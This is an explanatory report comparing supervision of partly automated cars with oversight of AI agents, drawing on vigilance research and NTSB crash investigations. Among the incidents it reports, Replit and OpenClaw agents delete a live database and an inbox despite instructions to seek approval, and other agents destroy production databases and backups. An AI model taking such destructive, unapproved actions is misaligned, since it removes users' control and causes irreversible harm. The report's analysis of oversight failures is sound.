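# Foreseeable misuse of partly autonomous AI, and oversight that depends on attentive people

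## Partial automation, supervision and foreseeable misuse

Some automated systems act on their own but are safe only while a person, the supervisor, watches them and steps in when they go wrong. The best-known examples are cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to run commands, send messages or buy things, often depend on the user to supervise them in the same way. Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The plainest example is a supervisor who stops watching.

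On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with its hands-free driving feature, BlueCruise, switched on, hit a Honda that was stationary in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the road was straight and lit and that the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds, but neither he nor the car braked or steered. Avoiding the crash depended on the driver. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because sensors at that range too easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect its automatic emergency braking to react in such conditions.

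In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. To save money, he wanted the new site to share cloud infrastructure with the old one. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent advised against this, but he went ahead. Claude Code then wiped the older site's production database, including two and a half years of records and the recovery snapshots. Grigorev teaches Terraform, the tool that managed the infrastructure, and in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* he described knowing the project so well that changing it felt natural. Tom's Hardware attributed the loss to improper supervision.

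### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. ISO (2022), the international standards body, repeats them in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its sensors or software are inadequate for the situation. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed. The driver is responsible for watching the road, spotting anything that needs a response, noticing the system's mistakes, and taking over. The system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Hands-free BlueCruise, for instance, works only on certain mapped highways and at up to 80 mph.

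At Level 3 the system also watches the road, and the person only has to be a "fallback-ready user", able to take over within a suitable time. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to supervise it within its operational design domain.

The driver of a Level 2 car therefore keeps nearly all of the responsibility but has almost nothing to do when the car is in hands-free mode on an empty highway.

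### The agent approval loop

An agent works towards a user's goal in a loop. Its model receives the goal and any available information about the files or web pages involved, then proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, checks the action against a set of rules. If the rules permit the action, the harness runs it immediately. If they require permission, the harness shows the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action, and waits. After an action runs, its result goes back to the model as text, and the model proposes the next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

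A permission prompt protects people only if the rules flag the dangerous action and the user reads and understands the request. Even then, the text on the screen may not show what the command will do. Adversa AI, a security company, lists a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code's guardrails were on but did not detect how a command would expand when it ran. The user lost every file they owned on that system.

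*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a five-level scale based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It treats this as a design choice separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools can run at any level. The paper illustrates all five levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the fourth, the agent plans and researches alone, and asks the user for a login, an access key or approval of the report's format.

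The table sets the two scales next to each other.

| Level | Driving: who watches the road | Driving: who takes over after a failure | Agents: what the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | No such level |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Operator: plans and decides, with help on request |
| 2 | Driver | Driver | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
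| 3 | System | Fallback-ready user | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | System | System, in limited conditions | Approver: clears blockers and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | System | System, in all conditions | Observer: reads the logs and holds an off-switch |

The levels of driving automation do not correspond to Feng and colleagues' levels of agent autonomy. A Level 2 driver must notice trouble unprompted, whereas an approver waits for a request and so is more like the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car. The closest counterpart to the Level 2 driver is a user who has turned off the prompts and watches the agent's output, ready to stop it. An agent that needs permission for every action ranks below Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because they count that much consultation as low autonomy. A coding agent therefore moves up the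 scale as its user exempts more commands from approval, even if the model stays the same.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep approvers engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The second question matters even when approvers are fully attentive, because they cannot refuse an action they are never asked to approve.

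### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers on human factors named the ways in which people and automation fail each other long before either product existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four terms:

- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the person operating it. Trust, workload and risk all influence it.
- *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or to make biased decisions.
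- *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are the common cause.
- *Abuse* is something designers and managers do. They automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator is left with whatever the machine does not cover.

The San Antonio driver's behaviour was misuse in this sense. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance, and cited Parasuraman and Riley for the concept. Overreliance overlaps with automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it usually works.

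Ford chose not to have its system slow for stationary objects at high speed because of the risk of false alarms. A car that brakes for road signs frightens its driver and endangers the traffic behind, and drivers soon switch such a feature off, which is an example of disuse. An agent that asks permission to read every harmless file risks the same response to its prompts. Abuse concerns the decisions of the people who defined the operator's job. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a supervisor's lapse may begin with a design decision.

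### How standards and law define foreseeable misuse

Product-safety standards use "misuse" more broadly, for any use the supplier did not intend. *Safety aspects* (2014), ISO/IEC's guide for people who write standards, gives the general definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The guide ranks safe design first among the remedies, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user, which may not substitute for the other two. Under that ranking, an instruction in the owner's manual to watch the road cannot be the main safeguard.

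For road vehicles, ISO defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider", adds that it can result from overconfidence in the system, and divides it into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can set off the dangerous behaviour itself. The standard gives the example of a driver who activates a highway feature in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse doesn't change the system's behaviour, but makes that behaviour harder to control or the accident worse. The example is a driver who falls asleep in a hands-free Level 2 car.

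ISO also describes how a driver's lapse leads to harm at Level 2. The driver must be inattentive while one condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention and another makes the car take a wrong path. The standard classes the camera's failure as an insufficiency of the product, just like the car's wrong path. A car that cannot detect or mitigate a predictable lapse therefore has a defect in its intended functionality, whether or not the driver is at fault.

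The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses similar words. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, in the European Commission's online *Article 3*, covers use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the system interacts with others, including other AI systems. Interaction with other systems matters for agents because they read web pages and exchange messages with other software. The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A company that advertises an agent as something to leave running overnight would therefore have trouble arguing that a user who left it unattended had misused it.

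These definitions depend on whether a user's mistake was predictable, not on whether the user made one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services had an outage in December after engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, and that Amazon called it "user error". That description may well be right, but it leaves open whether the error was predictable, which can also matter later for liability.

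The terms "abuse" and "misuse" can be confusing because their meanings vary between sources. In ISO 21448, "feature abuse" means deliberate user actions that clearly violate the intended use, which the standard leaves out of its scope, while Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for something designers and managers do. In much writing about AI, "misuse" means using a model to do harm, for example to write malware. ISO's definition of misuse excludes use with intent to cause harm, and the subject here is ordinary users with ordinary aims.

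### Wandering minds and deliberate lapses

A driver's mind can wander without any decision to stop supervising, even while their eyes stay on the road. Propping up a phone and starting a film is a choice, usually made because many earlier trips were uneventful. Many cases fall in between. The San Antonio driver was glancing at the navigation display for directions to a charging station, which was deliberate but hardly a decision to stop supervising. A week later, in Philadelphia, another BlueCruise driver hit two stationary cars after drinking and, the NTSB found, probably while using her phone.

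ISO 21448 does not cleanly settle whether watching a film in a self-steering car is foreseeable misuse or feature abuse. The viewer has altered nothing and means no harm, which points to misuse, but has clearly violated the intended use. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) is more direct in its terminology entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which covers both intentional and unintentional misuse. That seems the better reading for design purposes, since it is quite predictable that people will watch films in these cars. Intentional and unintentional misuse need different remedies, though. A chime may be enough to bring back a wandering mind, but someone who has chosen to watch a film will look up only long enough to silence it, and only a limit on what the car will do is likely to change that.

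A user who has approved thirty harmless actions by an AI agent may approve the thirty-first without taking it in, an unintended lapse known as approval fatigue. Users can also deliberately turn the approval prompts off. Adversa AI's list includes a developer who ran the coding tool Cursor in its "YOLO mode", with the guardrails off by design, and lost everything on the machine. "Misuse" is a doubtful label for this case because the vendor built and shipped that setting, so using it can hardly count as use the vendor did not intend, however predictable the result.

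### Where the comparison between cars and agents is weak

Most of the evidence about supervising partly autonomous systems comes from cars and aircraft, and it carries over to agents only in part.

The largest difference is time. The San Antonio driver had at most 12 seconds. An agent's proposed action can usually wait while the user reads it or looks something up, and some mistakes can be undone, unlike a fatal crash. But the user has this advantage only if the harness enforces the wait. Nolan (2025) described how an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval (a rollback later recovered the data). Willison (2026) reproduced a post by a user who had told the agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", watched it delete her inbox, could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.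 In both cases the approval step was only an instruction to the model, and no mechanism blocked the action. Once an action has started, the user may have less time to intervene than a driver on a highway. In April 2026 an agent destroyed the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, which took nine seconds according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

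Agent errors are also more varied. A Level 2 driver watches one scene for a fairly short list of failures, such as a car that does not brake or drifts out of its lane, and uses a skill every licensed driver has practised. The incidents on Adversa AI's list include a command that affected more than it appeared to, an ignored freeze on changes, and a tool that misread a failed step and then saved a folder of files over one another. A dangerous command looks much like the safe one before it, and recognising it can take specialist knowledge that the user was relying on the agent to supply. A user looking at the prompt is therefore weaker evidence of supervision than a driver looking at the road.

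Finally, a driver supervises one car, but a user may have several agents working at once, each on a different task and each producing prompts at moments the user did not choose, so attending to one means leaving the others unattended. Research on drivers therefore offers little guidance on this arrangement. Some of these agents may have no direct human supervisor, because Feng and colleagues' definition of a "user" includes another AI system.

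## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

The driver of a Level 2 car and the user of an AI agent are both watching for a fault that seldom occurs. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War. Boredom explains some of the lapses they found, but people also watch less closely because they have so often seen nothing go wrong.

### The vigilance decrement

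British airmen on wartime patrol over the Bay of Biscay spent hours watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built the clock test (1948), in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and the watcher had to report occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring for infrequent events, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly through the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

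A person can miss a signal for two different reasons, which signal detection theory separates. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell a signal from the background. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Both come from the hit rate H (the share of signals the person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless events the person reports as signals):

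sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms and ends with 50% hits and 2% false alarms. Sensitivity is about 2 both times, so the watcher can still detect signals as well as before. The watcher now misses half of them because the criterion has risen from 0 to about 1.

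In many vigilance experiments, the decline in detection over time was largely a shift of this kind. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that watchers adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy load on memory. A rested, alert supervisor can therefore still miss faults because they have learned to expect few.

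### Rare targets

Rarity makes people miss more targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often there was one to find. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a steeper fall in detection among players of a baggage-screening game, who spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

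Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by a very large 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, shifted about as much as novices. Telling people after every trial whether they had been right made the shift larger, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Drivers get similar feedback from every mile in which nothing goes wrong. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported more extreme results, which publication bias can cause.

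Mind wandering may matter more than this account suggests. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People made more mistakes when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect of targets being rare. But the participants received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller criterion shifts without feedback. Mind wandering may therefore explain less when people regularly get feedback that nothing was wrong.

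### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

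When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the automation was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on other things competing for people's attention, which leads them to neglect the task that appears not to need them. For example, a user might start an AI agent on a task and then turn to email. A Level 2 driver has no other duties but can still be distracted by a phone or food.

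### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, had described the wider problem ten years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave the parts they can't automate to people. Those parts are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Mackworth's results implied that nobody can watch well for much more than half an hour when little happens. An alarm could monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

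Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and a person who has not been controlling a process must work out its state before acting. The faults that force a takeover tend to be unusual ones, which need more skill than routine operation.

Bainbridge also argued that when a computer is given decisions because it makes them better or faster than a person could, the person cannot check each one in time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Users of coding agents are often in this position. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Buyers of Level 2 cars and users of agents usually get very little training.

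### What drivers do in Level 2 cars

Cameras in cars show a similar decline outside the laboratory. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed that group, added two more for a total of 29 drivers, and also counted eating, grooming and other tasks that occupy the hands and eyes. The table gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent on such tasks.

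| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. The increases in distraction are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, only one hour of Pilot Assist use was recorded for all of group A and about 36 minutes for group B, and group A's increase was not statistically significant. Group A also had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on, up from 0.5%, while group B almost never took both hands off.

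Group C supplied much more data and was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start. Its drivers also had newer software and different training, so the cause is uncertain. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), that these drivers relaxed sooner because they spent more time on roads where the system performs well.

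Automation also changes where drivers look. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Alberto Morando and colleagues studied 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Tesla's Level 2 system on the highway. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. Glances down or at the centre of the dashboard were the most common and the longest, and 22% of these lasted over two seconds. At the San Antonio driver's speed of 75 mph, a car covers 67 metres in two seconds. The drivers chose to make these routine takeovers, so the figures may not apply to the middle of a long, quiet stretch.

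Many owners also come to think of the car as the driver. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. Of those using General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body that ran the survey, thought design and marketing had contributed. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) cites Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song, and the name Autopilot, which evokes the aircraft system. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the product alone does not explain the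 gap between 12% and 53%.

### Seeing the hazard and not reacting

A driver supervising automation can look straight at a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues report three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Seventy-six of them supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

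Some of the drivers never put their hands on the wheel, and requiring them to do so did not change how drivers responded. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. The paper explains this as a mismatch of expectations, in which these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to respond to it. A camera that checked only where they were looking would have classified them as attentive.

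The scenario is realistic, since the NTSB found that in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, a vehicle ahead of the Ford swerved round the stationary car moments before the Ford hit it. But both Ford drivers were distracted, so the crashes do not show whether they would have reacted if they had been looking.

### Why warnings and manuals do little

Many of Victor's drivers crashed even though they knew what they were supposed to do. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), which analyses 54 of the participants, notes that the researchers had told them about their role as supervisors and the automation's limits, and reminded them when they looked away.

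*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) tests more directly whether warning people helps. It reanalyses experiments in which drivers watched video clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed immediate action. When hazards appeared in 4% of clips rather than 50%, drivers who received feedback were at least twice as likely to miss even the most dangerous quarter of them. In a version with still rarer hazards, half of the 32 participants learned about this effect beforehand. This made no detectable difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

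Each Volvo driver spent about 90 minutes with a researcher, far more instruction than a manual provides. The training for groups A and B stressed the limits of the automation, and those drivers were attentive for two weeks before growing more distracted. Group C, whose training stressed the benefits, was distracted from the beginning. Training on the limits may have delayed the distraction without preventing it, but this is uncertain because the groups also differed in other ways.

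Drivers stop watching partly because a manual can warn them that a system will sometimes fail, but not when. On almost every trip, a driver who ignores the warning comes to no harm, and each such trip makes the warning less believable. The product's name may also undermine the warning. InsideEVs' *IIHS* contrasts Tesla's manual, which calls Autopilot's steering a hands-on feature, with names that suggest more capability than the systems have. Reminders during the drive are better timed, but IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how drivers learn to satisfy them by nudging the wheel.

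### When better automation brings little safety

A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but its supervisor may catch a smaller share of them. The number that get through depends on both:

uncaught errors = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of the system's dangerous errors that the supervisor notices and stops. A driver who sees the parked car but waits for the automation to brake has not detected the error in this sense. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

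| Situation | Actions | Error rate | Detection rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable system, careful supervisor | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| More reliable system, supervisor barely watching | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.95 |
| More reliable system, supervisor half watching | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| The same, with ten times the work | 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |

In the second row, a tenfold improvement in the system brings almost no gain in safety. This happens only if the share of errors the supervisor misses rises almost as fast as the error rate falls. A supervisor who starts by missing 10% of errors can become at most ten times worse, so any improvement greater than tenfold would reduce the number of uncaught errors even if supervision stopped, provided the amount of work stayed the same.

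Detection also need not fall as far as 5%. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer but the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so people missed about 3 targets per 1,000 images instead of 35. The baggage game comes closer to the pessimistic case. An item that appears in 1% of bags and is detected 92% of the time is missed 0.8 times per 1,000 bags, while one that appears in 0.15% of bags and is detected 27% of the time is missed 1.1 times. Those frequencies are cut-offs, and many of the rare items appeared even less often. The game also had 78 kinds of banned item, so players were not waiting for a single rare event. Agents are similar, since each kind of mistake may be far rarer than mistakes in general.

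The last row of the table shows a more likely way for the total to rise, because people give more work to a system they trust. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to spot. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be those a supervisor is least likely to catch.

### Supervisors who keep watching

This decline in attention is common but not inevitable. People in the flight simulator stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, though designers wouldn't make a product erratic for that reason. Returning control to the operator from time to time is a more practical way to prevent complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the effect of doing so as well established.

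Practice can also stop the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981) in which people trained for several hundred trials, until they recognised targets automatically. Their detection then stayed stable throughout the session. Automatic recognition depends on targets that look much the same each time, so this training suits a driver learning to react to brake lights better than a user checking an agent's commands. More complex displays are not a dependable remedy. In some experiments people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they missed some signals throughout. Another experimenter found that watching three displays at once made the decrement worse.

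Misses caused by rarity have been harder to reduce. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that they also increased false alarms. More recently, researchers have had some success with other methods, such as the extra test items in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

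Leaving part of the driving to the driver may also help. In the 2021 Volvo trial, drivers using adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver, were no more disengaged than when driving manually. But IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that only four of these ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems. In the larger trial, group B was also more distracted with cruise control than without it during the last two weeks.

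Another option is to let the driver steer within the lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* presents this as promising. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise both allow it. ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely to treat their cars as self-driving, but BlueCruise was switched on in both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

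## What crash investigations found

Most of the detailed public evidence about fatal lapses in partly automated cars comes from the National Transportation Safety Board. In an April 2026 letter to Ford, the NTSB (2026) describes itself as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events in other kinds of transport. It determines a probable cause for each and recommends changes to those who could make them, but it cannot force them to comply. A separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can set vehicle standards and order recalls. The NTSB asks recipients to reply within 90 days, publishes the correspondence and grades the response, for example as "Open—Acceptable Response".

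The NTSB's access to evidence is also limited. The San Antonio driver declined an interview through his attorney. Google had not supplied the records for his second phone when the NTSB published its 2026 report, despite several subpoena requests. Findings about what a driver was doing therefore rest largely on what the car recorded.

### The Tesla crashes, 2016 to 2019

The first fatal US crash of a car in partial automation mode happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A truck turned left across the highway in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph without slowing, and its driver died. Autopilot monitored driver engagement by measuring torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and, according to the NTSB, detected torque for 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

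The board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the system let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against, such as on a highway with crossing traffic.

In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car in Culver City, California, when that car changed lanes. The Tesla sped up and hit a parked fire engine at about 31 mph, injuring no one. Victor's test-track experiments used almost the same situation. Investigators again found that the probable cause was the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, along with a design that permitted both.

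Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. Unlike in the first two crashes, the automation caused the danger instead of failing to react to it. The driver had told his wife that the car had veered towards the same barrier before. The board's probable cause included the steering error, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot, and it listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

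The March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck crossed the highway, a Tesla went under its trailer at nearly 70 mph, and the driver died. He had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier, so a long, dull stretch of watching cannot explain his lapse. By then the board had been asking carmakers for about a year and a half to stop these systems from working on unsuitable roads. It now listed among the contributing factors Tesla's failure to do so and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers had.

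NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in a March 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, that overreliance had played a role in all four crashes. She added that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane-centring because she knows she would get distracted.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The drivers in those cases were private owners with little or no training. The operator in a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was an Uber employee whose job was to watch a test car. The car was running Uber's experimental self-driving software when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and prosecutors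 later charged her.

The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of its operators and its lack of any adequate way to deal with their complacency. Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the footage, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator was trained and paid to watch the road, and she still failed to do so. An employer can supervise its operators in ways that a carmaker can't supervise its customers, but Uber had done little of this.

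### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

The Fords in the two 2024 crashes had safeguards that the earlier Teslas lacked. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and hands-free BlueCruise worked only on mapped highways. The NTSB had been urging other carmakers to adopt measures like these since the Williston crash. Consumer Reports and the IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, about half an hour into the driver's trip home to Houston. The NTSB concluded from the Honda's bulbs and police video that at least some of its rear lights were probably on. The driver ahead of the Ford had steered around the Honda. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but the car's camera had recorded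 him looking mostly at the central screen in the five seconds before the crash.

The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of about 0.33 grams per decilitre, roughly four times the legal limit in Texas. That may be why he had stopped in the middle of a highway, but investigators could not establish the reason.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The contributing factors were the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the Ford's automation, including its emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda.

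The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95 where the limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The 23-year-old Ford driver was travelling at 72 mph with hands-free BlueCruise on. Neither she nor the car braked or steered to avoid the stopped cars, and the Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both of the other drivers died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out.

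The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later. The legal limit was 0.08. She had also used cannabis. A picture taken inside the car two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, while the monitoring system recorded her as watching the road.

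The probable cause was that she failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, an impairment cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, probably by her phone. The NTSB attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" BlueCruise. Her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without effective control of speed also contributed. The word "misuse" does not appear in the San Antonio finding. The NTSB reserves it for deliberate acts such as texting, but Parasuraman and Riley define it more broadly, so their definition covers both drivers.

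The NTSB concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to spot the hazard and start to avoid it. The evidence is stronger in San Antonio, where the view was clear for 12 seconds. In Philadelphia, the curve of the road allowed about five seconds at the Ford's speed of 72 mph, and another car blocked the view for an unknown part of that time before swerving away, so a sober, watchful driver at that speed might still have hit the Elantra. The NTSB argued that an attentive driver keeping to 45 mph would have had up to eight seconds.

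Emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either. In Philadelphia the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact and gave it a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. The tests these cars had passed ran at no more than about 50 mph. From September 2029 a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, close to the San Antonio speed, and braking from the same distance would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 39 mph. A study the NTSB cites puts the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

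### Drivers who knew the system

The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. In San Antonio, it ruled out inexperience because the driver had bought the car new, had driven nearly 12,000 miles and showed in conversation with Ford that he knew how BlueCruise worked.

The evidence from the Philadelphia crash does not fully support this claim. Investigators never interviewed the driver and could not determine how much experience she had with the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. They inferred that she knew something about BlueCruise from the way she probably held the phone, in a position that did not trigger an alert. She may have held it there to avoid an alert, or only because it was comfortable.

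According to the NTSB, familiarity can itself lead drivers to disengage, as the Volvo trials also suggested. If so, better instructions would have done little to help the San Antonio driver. The NTSB therefore prefers systems designed to keep drivers engaged over warnings and directives.

### What became of the recommendations

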